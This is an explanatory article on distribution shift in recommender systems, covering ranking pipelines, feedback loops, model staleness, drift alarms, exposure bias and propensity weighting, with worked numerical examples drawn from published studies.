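# Distribution shift in recommender systems: how users drift toward unrelated or harmful items

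## How recommender systems learn from behaviour and how their data shift

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each person from a catalogue too large to look through. The items may be videos, posts, songs or products. Most large recommenders use machine learning. Engineers fit a statistical model to records of how people responded to earlier recommendations, then use it to predict how people will respond to new ones. This works as long as new behaviour resembles the recorded behaviour. Distribution shift is a change over time in the data a model receives, relative to the data it was trained on.

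The data any commercial model receives change as the world changes. A recommender also helps produce its own data, because people can click only on what the feed shows them, and what they watch this month may alter what they like next month. Researchers and regulators worry that this process can gradually shift a feed toward items that are unrelated to a person's tastes or harmful to them, while the operator's metrics still look good. They disagree considerably about how often this happens.

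### From a catalogue to a feed

Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* (last updated June 2026) describes three stages in choosing what appears on Instagram's Explore page. Retrieval gathers up to 1,500 photos and videos, some from authors the user has engaged with and some similar to items the user has engaged with. An early ranking model cuts these to 100. A more complex neural network then ranks the 100 by how likely the user is to like, save or otherwise engage with them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes a similar process in the code that X published in 2025. X's For You timeline starts with about 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't follow. Models rank the posts, filters remove those that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a mixing step adds advertisements.

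The stages exist mainly to save computation. An elaborate ranking model would take too long to run over a whole catalogue, so candidate selection uses a faster comparison. A common method, the two-tower network, turns the user and the item into separate lists of numbers and measures how close they are. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), the priority at this stage is above all not to miss relevant items, even if some irrelevant ones slip through. *OneMall* (2026), which describes the shopping recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, explains that only the ranking model uses features joining a user to an item, such as the user's past purchases of goods with the same tag, and that its predictions are much more accurate as a result. But the ranking model can't recommend an item that candidate selection left out, so nobody clicks on that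 item and the next model gets no evidence about it.

Ranking ends in a single score. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out the formula X uses. For each post the model estimates the probability *p* of every kind of reaction, and the platform multiplies each probability by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

In the 2023 version of the code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, the reply weight fell to 5.0. Li and Gao point out that the weights, unlike the predicted probabilities, are the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth.

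Two invented posts show how much that judgment can affect the ranking. A contentious post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 4% chance of a like, while a kitten photo has a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like. With replies weighted at 13.5 and likes at 0.5, the contentious post scores 0.29 and the kitten photo about 0.27. If the reply weight drops to 5.0 and the like weight stays the same, the scores become 0.12 and about 0.23, so the kitten photo now ranks higher even though no user has changed.

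A last step often adjusts the order for reasons other than predicted engagement. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetisation among them. Real platforms are also more complex than this outline. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports that Instagram's recommendations use over 1,000 machine-learning models. Outsiders can inspect little of these systems. Bekavac and Mayer had access to X's code, but found 13 places where the running system depends on an unreleased model, service, list or setting. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

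### Engagement signals and explicit preferences

An engagement signal is behaviour that a platform treats as a sign of interest, such as a click, a like or viewing time. Meta's page on Explore lists dozens of predictions based on such signals, including the chance that a user will spend more than five seconds on a post or watch more than 95% of a video. An explicit preference is what users say they want, for instance by answering a survey or pressing "Not Interested". Explore has this button and a Tune Your Algorithm feature for requesting more or less of a type of content.

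Viewing time accumulates whether or not the viewer thinks about it, while pressing a button takes a decision, so a platform will usually have far more data on viewing time. It can compensate by giving button presses more weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on the 2023 release, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, reports that negative feedback carries a high weight in the score, though only as a predicted probability that the user would press the button. The essay welcomes the high weight and argues for more explicit and intuitive controls.

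What people watch doesn't always match what they want to see. For example, a person can watch footage of a car crash to the end and hope never to see another. A 2025 audit by Milli and colleagues, reviewed by Li and Gao, found that X's timeline amplified divisive content that users said they did not want.

### Logging, retraining and the feedback loop

After showing a feed, the platform records what happened. At Kuaishou, *OneMall* explains, each exposure of an item to a user becomes one training example, containing the features at that moment and the actual outcome. Engineers then update the model, often on a rolling schedule. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *SAGE-PAIR* that outcomes tend to arrive too slowly for this schedule. Activity and responses can change from one day to the next, before there are enough outcomes to retrain the model.

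*Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from the music service Spotify, stresses that these logs contain only the combinations of user, item and context that the deployed system showed. At serving time, the same model has to score a much broader set of candidates. Tests on logged data can therefore miss improvements. In the paper's own trial, a modified model for ranking songs in personalised playlists did no better than the existing one on logged data, but it produced substantially more listening engagement in a live comparison with millions of users.

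Recommendations shape users' behaviour, which becomes training data for later recommendations, creating a feedback loop. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe it as two coupled systems, each with an internal state that the other's output can alter. The recommender's state includes its estimates of what people like, and the viewer's state includes their actual preferences and perhaps their patience. Creators are also part of the loop, because they adjust what they make to what the platform promotes. Training on a fixed dataset lets the user's behaviour change the model but leaves out the model's effect on the user. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) uses the term algorithmic confounding for the result of training on data from people whom recommendations have already influenced. From such data alone, it is hard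 to tell whether someone watches cookery videos because they like cooking or because the feed kept offering them.

### The kinds of shift

Let *x* stand for a situation (this user, this item, this moment) and *y* for the response, say 1 for a click and 0 for none. The log is then a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every pairing of situation and response. It splits into two factors:

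P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes which situations come up, and P(y | x) describes how people respond in a given situation. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) applies two standard terms to recommenders. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), where different users, items or contexts appear but responses to a given item stay the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), where a given user responds differently to a given item. Usage varies between papers. *Shift Happens* (2021), for example, uses "concept shift" more narrowly, for cases where the overall frequency of situations, or of responses, stays the same.

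Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends in practice on which features the engineers include in *x*. If *x* includes the number of dieting videos a person watched last week, a growing interest in dieting videos appears partly as a change in *x*, and a monitoring tool may label it covariate shift. The person's interests have still changed, which is called preference drift whatever its cause.

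Whatever its kind, a shift can be caused by something other than the recommender (an outside shift) or by the recommender's own output (an induced shift). *ELBO_TDS* (2025) mentions seasons, media influence, and the company's own flash sales and marketing campaigns as outside causes. Krueger and colleagues coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for the induced kind. X's new reply weight is a borderline case. Engineers chose it, but it affects the data through what the feed shows, so it belongs with the induced shifts.

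| | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside** | A pandemic brings in new users, or new content floods the catalogue | A news event changes how the same people respond to the same item |
| **Induced** | The feed shows more of one topic, or drives some users away | Repeated exposure changes what a user likes or believes |

Krueger and colleagues give an example for each cell of the bottom row. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, and the recommender's measured performance may rise because the moderate readers left. For changed responses, they cite experiments in which seeing a fake news story made people later rate it as more accurate. They acknowledge that they are presuming these people will also click on more such stories.

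### A thousand impressions

Suppose a feed produces 1,000 impressions, where an impression is one item shown to one person. Sport items make up 800 of them and dieting items the other 200.

| | Sport | Dieting | Clicks | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 800 at 10% | 200 at 5% | 80 + 10 = 90 | 9% |
| Only the mix changes | 500 at 10% | 500 at 5% | 50 + 25 = 75 | 7.5% |
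| Only the response to dieting changes | 800 at 10% | 200 at 15% | 80 + 30 = 110 | 11% |
| Both change | 500 at 10% | 500 at 8% | 50 + 40 = 90 | 9% |

When only the mix changes, which is pure covariate shift, the overall click rate falls to 7.5% even though tastes haven't changed, and someone at the company starts looking for a fault. When the click rate on dieting videos triples, which is concept shift, the overall rate rises to 11% and an engagement dashboard shows an improvement. The rise is real, but the dashboard doesn't show why people have become three times as likely to click on dieting videos, or whether they are glad of it.

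The shift in the bottom row is harder to detect. Raschka notes in *Machine Learning Q and AI* that a change in P(x) can offset a change in P(y | x) and leave the overall response rate the same. In this row, clicks on dieting have quadrupled, from 10 to 40, but the overall click rate is unchanged. An operator who tracked the mix of topics and the click rate for each one would notice immediately. The next section covers the statistics for doing this at scale, along with the production models.

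Even a figure for each topic can mislead, because it averages over users. The 30 clicks in the 11% case could come from a mild rise in curiosity across the whole audience. They could also come from 160 impressions at the old rate of 5%, which makes 8 clicks, plus 40 impressions at 55%, which makes 22. If those 40 impressions all went to a handful of users, any harm would probably fall on them.

At first the model still predicts a 5% click rate for dieting videos, so it ranks them lower than their actual rate warrants. After retraining, it predicts 15% for dieting and 10% for sport, and the feed shows more dieting videos. If the mix moves to 500 and 500 at these new rates, the overall click rate rises again, to 12.5%. An outside event, such as a January fashion for weight loss, may have started the change, but the recommender's output now extends it through a feedback loop.

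Shift can therefore do two kinds of damage. It can make predictions worse, so that the platform gets fewer clicks and users get frustrated, and fresh data usually help with this. Predictions can also be accurate but serve an interest that is bad for the user. Fresh data do not help with that, and in the example, retraining brings more dieting videos into the feed. A company that monitors only prediction error will treat such a feed as a success.

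### Unrelated, harmful, and compared with what

Drift toward unrelated items means that recommendations move away from the user's own tastes, as when a listener who plays mostly jazz is recommended more and more chart music. An analyst can measure it by comparing the recommendations with the listener's history or stated interests. Drift toward harmful items means that recommendations move toward items that somebody has judged harmful, so measuring it requires labels that record those judgements. Either kind of drift can occur without the other. The jazz listener gets poor recommendations but comes to no harm, while someone with an eating disorder who watches every dieting video to the end may get recommendations that closely fit their behaviour and make them ill.

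Labels are hard to agree on. A doctor's advice about weight and a video in praise of starvation can both fall under "dieting". Misinformation has no agreed definition at the level of the individual claim, so Li and Gao labelled posts by the credibility of the websites they link to. This method can be applied when a post is recommended, before anyone has checked its claim, but it mislabels true stories from sites with low credibility. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as Bekavac and Mayer summarise it, requires very large platforms to assess risks such as the spread of illegal content and negative effects on elections, public health and minors. An auditor has to turn these even broader categories into a rule for sorting videos, and two competent auditors may well write different rules.

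Even with a definition, measuring drift "toward" a topic requires a baseline. In the example, dieting initially made up 20% of impressions. That is four times its share of the catalogue if 5% of the catalogue is about dieting, but half its share of posts from accounts the user follows if those accounts post about dieting 40% of the time. Other possible baselines are the same user's feed three months ago, the feed of a brand-new account, or that of a hold-out group, meaning randomly chosen users who do not receive a change. Only the hold-out group isolates the effect of the change, and outside researchers can almost never set one up.

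Li and Gao used a different baseline. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking formula in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election, then compared how much exposure low-credibility posts got under that formula and under other scoring rules. Changing the formula's weights barely narrowed the exposure gap between low- and high-credibility posts, and sometimes widened it. A rule that promoted posts only once they were likely to draw replies or quotes narrowed it considerably. Their claim that the algorithm favours misinformation is therefore relative to a different algorithm and was tested on simulated users. A comparison with a purely chronological feed could give a different result.

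## Models that go stale when the world changes

A trained model reflects how people behaved up to a certain date. If its weights stay fixed while the world changes, its predictions usually get worse, and engineers then call the model stale. They usually fix this by training it on newer data. How new the data must be, and whether the old data is still useful, depends on what is changing.

### Film ratings at Netflix

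In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) tried reducing the weight of older ratings at many different rates, and got the best accuracy with no reduction. The data were more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. A single customer leaves few ratings, and an old one still helps to show which films are related, even if the customer's taste has since changed.

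So the model kept all the ratings and let its own terms vary with time. Leaving out a term for which films a person chose to rate, the predicted rating of film *i* by user *u* on day *t* is

r = μ + bᵢ(t) + bᵤ(t) + qᵢ · pᵤ(t)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is how far the film tends to score above or below that average, and bᵤ is how far the user tends to rate above or below it. The last term matches the film's traits *q* with the user's tastes *p*. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* scores 0.5 above average, and Joe, a critical viewer, rates 0.3 below average, so the prediction is 3.9 before the last term is added. The film's traits have no *t* because a film doesn't change after its release.

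The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, in stars. With no matching term and nothing allowed to change over time, it was 0.9799. Letting each film's standing change over time cut the error to 0.9771, and letting each user's generosity change too cut it to 0.9731. Adding a separate adjustment for each user on each day lowered it to 0.9605. The full model with 10 taste dimensions had a lower error (0.8971) than a model with 200 that ignored time (0.9009). But an adjustment for one day can only help predict other ratings from that day, so some of the gain comes from explaining past behaviour better. Koren did not try to forecast how tastes would change.

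In early 2004 the average rating in the Netflix data jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Lenient newcomers were not the cause, because customers who had been rating since before 2003 showed the same jump. When Koren split the predictions into their parts, the general terms showed a single jump, perhaps because Netflix had changed the wording attached to the stars. The matching term began a steady rise at the same time, as one would expect if Netflix's recommender had started finding people better films. That recommender drove 60% of rentals, according to a press report that Koren cites. So some of the shift in this early dataset was probably induced by the recommender rather than by changing public taste.

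### From weekly retraining to a live stream

Behaviour toward advertisements changes faster than taste in films, and advertisers pay by the click, so advertising teams have closely measured how models go stale. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a model that combined decision trees with logistic regression and beat either method alone by over 3%. The Facebook engineers trained on one day's data and tested on the days that followed. Accuracy fell as the delay grew, and retraining daily instead of weekly reduced the error by about 1%. They measured error as normalised entropy, which divides the model's average error by that of a forecast giving every impression the same overall click rate.

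ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, cut the delay in updating its recommender from days to minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that logs users' actions in one queue and the features of each request in another. A joining program pairs them by request key and sends the resulting examples straight to the training machines. Most of the model consists of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual users and items. Only a few of these change in any given minute, so the system copies just those to the machines that serve recommendations. The shared layers of the neural network change more slowly, and ByteDance updates them once a day.

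Liu and colleagues tested update intervals on a public dataset of seven days of ad clicks from Criteo. They trained on five days, then replayed the other two as if live. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
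| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours gives about two-thirds of the improvement, and halving the interval from an hour to 30 minutes adds only 0.02 points. Gains were far larger in a live comparison on a ByteDance ads model, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues don't give the underlying AUC values or the age of the batch-trained model, so it is hard to know why the live gains were so much larger than those in the replay.

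### The COVID-19 shock

The pandemic changed behaviour within weeks. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021) follows an airline pricing model that predicted whether a customer would buy a ticket. Recommender systems face the same problem when behaviour changes. The model learned from data from March to December 2019, and the researchers tracked its AUC from January 2020 to April 2021. The distribution of one input, the number of days between a booking request and the flight, changed once the pandemic began. The researchers examined both covariate shift and concept shift, since travellers were booking at different times and might also have been willing to pay different prices.

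*The Role of Bias in News Recommendation* (2022) compares Austrian news clicks from a week before the pandemic with clicks from the week before the peak of each of three waves. In the first wave, nearly all clicks went to articles about COVID-19, and in the third, almost half still did. The number of reading sessions rose by 60%. The researchers trained a separate version of BERT4Rec, a model that predicts the next article from the sequence of earlier ones, on each period's data. The versions trained on pandemic weeks recommended articles on similar topics more often than the version trained on the pre-pandemic week.

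That experiment shows what a recommender learns from such data, but the researchers ran it offline, so no reader saw the recommendations. Editors also published far more about the virus, and readers were presumably keener to read about it. Click logs alone can't separate these two causes of the clicks.

A model that has adapted to a crisis may be wrong again when the crisis ends. A single accuracy score from one period doesn't measure how well an algorithm retains old patterns through retraining or how quickly it picks up new ones. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose testing algorithms for both.

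### How quickly production models age

More recent production papers distinguish between an old model and old information about the user. At the Russian search company Yandex, a large model condenses each person's history into an embedding, which the system stores until the next refresh. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each in search advertising. Using a five-day-old embedding reduced the model's improvement by 0.38 points, while using a six-month-old model reduced it by 3.40 points. For scale, the deployed configuration's improvement in the paper's main comparison was 11.7 points.

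Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining matters much more than frequently refreshing the embeddings. But they compare a six-month-old model with five-day-old embeddings. Per day of delay, the old embedding loses about 0.08 points and the old model about 0.02. Their conclusion is reasonable for Yandex, which refreshes a user's embedding after every ad click and everyone's once a week, so the embeddings never get very old, but a company that refreshes them less often couldn't rely on it.

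Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, ran a cleaner test on a real-time ad bidding system. They froze a model's weights, kept users' histories up to date, and measured the model's advantage over the production system zero to four days after training. The advantage shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. If that decline stayed linear well beyond the four days they tested, the new model's 0.81% advantage in their main offline comparison would disappear in a little over two weeks. Their paper shares two authors with the Yandex paper, so the results are not entirely independent.

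They responded by fine-tuning the model every day on clicks from the latest three days. The model still takes in up to a year of each user's history as input, so this differs from the discarding of old data that failed on the Netflix ratings. Old behaviour still describes the user, and training on recent clicks adjusts how the model uses it.

Daily retraining is common elsewhere too. *TubiFM* (2026) reports it for a streaming service, to track shifts in behaviour. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) proposes updating models at three speeds: small local adjustments within the hour, a full synchronisation every hour, and complete retraining over days or weeks. *HMAF* (2026), which describes an advertising system at the Chinese company Meituan, also retrains daily, but the new model goes live only if its AUC, computed within groups,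 stays within 5% of the current model's. This should catch a training run that went wrong. As worded, the rule would also hold back a model that was more than 5% better, which retraining might well produce just after a shock.

Even a fresh model can recommend stale items, such as a preview of a match that has already finished. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes filters in Google's Discover feed that remove items that newer ones have superseded or that are past their useful life. Over a two-year deployment, the filters reduced users' complaints about stale items by 54.9%. Complaints are a useful measure because people may click on a headline before they realize it is outdated.

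### AI-generated content as a change in supply

Generative AI has changed the content that recommenders choose from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. This estimate corrects for the AI-text detector's errors. The uncorrected figures are substantially higher, even for the years before commercial language models existed.

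For video, the measurements come from search results and keyword samples. The non-profit AI Forensics chose to study search results on TikTok and Instagram because personalised feeds depend heavily on behaviour, and someone who watches AI-generated clips will get more of them (*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 2025). The preprint *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) summarises a June 2025 audit by AI Forensics, in which roughly 25% of top search results for common hashtags on the two platforms contained AI-generated material. The preprint's own sample of 10,722 posts came from keyword searches on four platforms. None of these figures measures the share of AI-generated video in people's feeds, which could be much higher or lower than 25% and surely varies a lot between users.

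The influx is a covariate shift at first, and it is hard to handle for systems that learn an embedding for each item. Monolith, for example, gives an item its own embedding only after it has appeared a minimum number of times. If thousands of new clips each get a handful of views, the model has to score them by general features such as topic or sound, and what it learned about those features from human-made videos may not apply to them.

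Tracking the share of AI-generated video also requires knowing which videos are AI-generated. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated files with standard provenance signals, the platforms labelled only 61% of them. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on high-risk topics. Counting labels would therefore understate the shift, and if labelling improved, the count would rise even if the share of AI-generated video stayed the same.

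### Three alarms and what sets them off

The simplest way to detect a stale model is to check its calibration, the number of clicks it predicted divided by the number observed, which should ideally be 1. AUC can't replace this check because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model doubled every predicted probability, its AUC would stay the same, but advertisers would bid on clicks that never came. Ovchinnikov and colleagues note that predicted click rates are used directly in auctions and budget pacing, so calibration matters as much as ranking.

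Another way to detect shift is to keep old versions of the model, test them all on today's impressions, and plot their errors against their age, much as the Facebook team did. A steeper curve means a faster shift. However, the current model chose today's impressions, and the old versions might have chosen others. Some platforms address this problem by recommending a small share of items at random.

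Neither of these alarms works until responses arrive. A third kind compares old and new inputs and needs no responses at all. The population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, divides the data into categories and adds up, over all of them:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The feed in the previous section moved from 80% sport and 20% dieting to 50% of each. Sport contributes (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.14, and dieting contributes (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.27, for a total of about 0.42. By convention, analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. The formula is undefined if a category's old share was zero, as with a new type of content, so analysts merge small categories or add a small constant.

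The table shows calibration and the index for that feed of 1,000 impressions. The model predicts a 10% click rate on sport and 5% on dieting throughout.

| What changes | Predicted clicks | Observed clicks | Predicted ÷ observed | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The mix moves to 50/50 | 75 | 75 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Dieting click rate rises to 15% | 90 | 110 | 0.82 | 0 |
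| The mix moves to 50/50 and dieting rises to 8% | 75 | 90 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Sport falls to 7.5% and dieting rises to 15% | 90 | 90 | 1.00 | 0 |

When concept shift changes tastes but not the mix, every share stays the same, so each term of the index is zero times the logarithm of one, and the index is exactly zero however much tastes have changed. Calibration catches the rise in dieting clicks but fails in the bottom row, where two opposite changes cancel out. Calculating calibration for each topic reveals both changes, with ratios of 1.33 for sport and 0.33 for dieting. Comparing error by model age would also work, because a model retrained on the new behaviour would have clearly lower error than the old one on the same impressions.

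### How retraining can speed up a feedback loop

As in the dieting example, retraining makes the predictions accurate again, and the feed then follows the new click rates, whatever caused them.

*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop at YouTube Music, where the ranking model trains continuously on the last four weeks of logs. Listeners often replay familiar songs, so those songs come to fill the homepage, while new releases rank lower because they have little history.

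The team tested six remedies and one combination on the homepage for two weeks, with millions of daily visitors in each group. One remedy multiplied the scores of recent releases without changing the model, but the team reports that continuous training neutralised this kind of adjustment. The largest rise in new releases came from estimating the model's uncertainty and favouring items whose scores were uncertain, which somewhat reduced engagement or diversity. Because every group had a continuously trained model, the experiment doesn't show how much slower the loop would run with less frequent retraining.

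How much retraining frequency matters probably depends on how fast people change. If listeners take a week to adjust their habits to a changed feed, retraining every 30 days makes each cycle of the feedback loop last up to 37 days, so about ten cycles fit in a year. Daily retraining shortens the cycle to eight days, so about 45 fit. Retraining every minute raises this only to 52, because nearly all the remaining delay is the week listeners take to adjust. Updates by the minute could make a much bigger difference for quick reactions, such as clicking on whatever is already popular.

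Frequent retraining can also keep the stability index from detecting gradual change. Engineers usually compare new data with the data the current model was trained on, so each retraining resets the comparison. If dieting content grows from 20% to 50% of a feed by one percentage point a week, the index stays below 0.001 when each week is compared with the one before, but reaches 0.42 when the final week is compared with the mix 30 weeks earlier. A fixed reference period would reveal the change, but not whether the audience or the recommender caused it.

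## Random recommendations as a check on logged data

The drift alarms in the previous section rely mostly on logs, which record responses only to items the recommender showed. Those responses also come mainly from users it predicted would be interested. Researchers call this exposure bias.

Suppose 20% of gardening fans and 4% of other people click on a gardening video when they see one. If the feed shows gardening videos only to fans, the logged click rate is 20%. If the feed then shows them to equal numbers of fans and others, the rate falls to 12%, though nobody's taste has changed. This is covariate shift, but on a dashboard with one click rate per topic it would look like a loss of interest in gardening. Other factors also affect the rate. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) lists the creator's existing audience and when the item circulated.

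People's choices about which songs to rate add to the bias. In 2006, 5,400 users of Yahoo!'s LaunchCast radio service each rated ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports that four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer in this survey than among the ratings the same people had chosen to give. Harsher rating in the survey doesn't fully explain the gap, because when someone had rated the same song in both settings, which happened about 1,700 times in the wider study, the two ratings agreed well.

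### Random videos in Kuaishou's feed

A platform can measure exposure bias by showing some items at random. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a public dataset from such an experiment on Kuaishou's video app, which ran from 22 April to 8 May 2022. Each time the recommender produced a list for one of the selected users, the system had a fixed, undisclosed probability of replacing one video with another drawn uniformly at random from a pool of 7,583. Users didn't know about the experiment. Gao and colleagues started with over 200,000 users and kept the 27,285 who had seen at least ten random videos, which presumably favours heavy viewers. These users were shown random videos about 1.19 million times, or an average of 43 times each.

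Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, used this dataset to test dashboards that rank content categories by average engagement. Companies use these rankings to decide what to promote. The main measure was the watch ratio, the share of a video's length the person watched, capped at 1.

The researchers kept only users and videos that appeared in both the production log and the random log, and only users whose production log covered at least five categories. Dropping a user can leave a video with no viewers in one of the logs, so they repeated the cuts until there were no more users or videos to remove. This left 12,472 users, 5,486 videos in 38 categories, 180,645 production impressions and 467,919 random ones. There are more random impressions than production impressions because this version of the dataset includes production impressions only for videos in the pool.

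Pairing the logs rules out the explanation that they cover different people or videos, but it doesn't pair individual impressions. A user may have seen one cookery video through the recommender and a different one at random, at another time of day and another place in the list. The five-category rule also removed about half of the production log's users. It would tend to exclude people whose feeds had narrowed to one or two themes, as well as people who had just watched few videos from the pool. Relaxing the rule to one category nearly doubled the number of users and hardly changed the main result, which is somewhat reassuring.

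### Level, shape, rank and decisions

On average, people watched 34% of a video when the recommender chose it and 13% when it was chosen at random. This gap of about 20 percentage points measures only one of the ways a production log can be wrong about categories, an error in the overall level. If the log makes every category look 20 points too popular, the level is wrong but the differences between categories, which Zhang and colleagues call the shape, are right. Small errors in shape may leave the ranking of categories unchanged, and a wrong ranking matters to a company only if it changes what the company picks.

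The table compares the production log with the random log, before and after a simple adjustment for differences between users.

| Measure | Production log | After user adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per category, level included | 0.194 | 0.039 |
| Average error per category, shape only | 0.049 | 0.039 |
| Rank correlation (1 means the same order) | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Categories shared with the random log's top ten | 7 | 8 |
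| Watch ratio lost by picking the wrong ten | 0.016 | 0.010 |

Before any adjustment, most of the error in the production log is in the overall level of response. A company that used the log to forecast how a general audience would respond would be badly wrong, though it could still use the log to pick ten categories and get seven of them right.

Zhang and colleagues also split the error by source. About 73% of the average gap arose because people watched more of the same video when the recommender had placed it. The other 27% arose because the recommender showed the better-watched videos in each category more often. For shape, the split was roughly half and half. These shares don't identify causes. People may have watched more of the same video because the recommender
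 chose better-matched viewers, a better moment or a better position in the list, which the dataset doesn't record.

### When a simple user adjustment helps

The adjustment subtracts each user's average watch ratio from that user's watch ratios before averaging by category. For example, a patient viewer might watch 60% of each video and an impatient one 20%. If the patient viewer's feed is mostly cookery and the impatient viewer's is mostly sport, cookery looks far more popular in the log, even though neither viewer prefers it to sport. Subtracting each viewer's average removes this misleading difference.

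The adjustment can fail when people's tastes differ by category. Suppose gardening fans watch 40% of a gardening video, other people skip it at once, and everyone watches 25% of any other video. If only fans are shown gardening videos, the adjustment compares how much they watch of those with how much they watch of other videos, and so ranks gardening higher. If equal numbers of fans and other people were shown gardening videos, the average watched would be 20%, lower than the 25% for other videos.

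In the Kuaishou data, the adjustment cut the total error by 80%, but this figure overstates what the adjustment does by itself. Subtracting averages removes the level, so the researchers replaced it with the overall average from the random log, which a company with no random traffic couldn't do. The error in shape, which the adjustment has to fix by itself, fell by only 21%. The change in rank correlation was too small to distinguish from zero, and when the researchers used clicks instead of watch ratio, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

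The evidence that the adjustment improves decisions is also weak. The interval for the improvement in the table's last row narrowly includes zero. A variant that counts every impression equally seemed to help when picking ten categories, but this result did not hold after the researchers corrected for making six such comparisons. When picking five categories, the original adjustment increased the estimated loss from 0.009 to 0.015.

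Zhang and colleagues then simulated 100 platforms whose true averages they knew. When the recommender favoured certain users, the equal-count variant cut the error in shape from 0.030 to 0.016. When tastes also differed by category, it cut the error from 0.025 to 0.015. When the recommender favoured the better videos within each category, the error barely changed (0.0218 to 0.0214), because adjusting for users can't correct an unbalanced choice of videos.

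The random traffic itself provided a more useful correction. The researchers measured each category's gap between the two logs from 22 to 30 April, then subtracted those gaps from the production averages for 1 to 8 May. The average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025, compared with 0.053 when they subtracted the same amount from every category, and nine of the top ten categories were right. The test covers one following week and only users who came back. The correction also relies on the recommender continuing to choose viewers in much the same way. A major retraining could change the gaps, and the company would need new random traffic to check.

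### Weighting each response by its chance of appearing

Inverse propensity weighting is meant to correct the log. It weights each response by one divided by the item's propensity, which is the chance that the system showed the item to that user. For example, suppose there are 1,000 gardening fans and 1,000 other people, with the same click rates as before.

| | Chance of seeing the video | Impressions | Clicks | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
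|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 0.9 | 900 | 180 | 1.11 | 200 |
| Others | 0.1 | 100 | 4 | 10 | 40 |

The log has 184 clicks on 1,000 impressions, a rate of 18.4%. The weighted clicks add up to 240 for 2,000 people, which gives the correct rate of 12%. Each click from the second group counts ten times because, for every person in that group who saw the video, nine didn't.

Errors in logged data can reverse a comparison between two models, and weighting can correct this. In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues hid about 95% of a complete table of film ratings in a realistic pattern, then scored several deliberately flawed models. One predicted five stars for many films that people would have given one star. Another predicted five stars for films that people would have given four, a much milder mistake. On the visible ratings the first model looked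 far better, with an average error of 0.011 against 0.173, because people seldom rate films they dislike. The true errors were 0.102 and 0.026, respectively, and the weighted estimates matched both.

Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities because they had set them. Operators of real platforms usually have to estimate them, which the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) called an open problem for exposure bias.

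Even when propensities are known exactly, very small ones make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the chance that a non-fan sees the gardening video is 0.005. About five of the 1,000 non-fans will see it, and usually none of them clicks. The weighted estimate is then 200 clicks for 2,000 people, or 10%. About one time in six, a single non-fan clicks, that click counts as 200, and the estimate jumps to 20%. Over many repetitions the average is still 12%, but any single estimate is usually either 10% or 20%. If the chance is zero, as in the opening example, there are no non-fan clicks to weight and the estimate stays at 10%.

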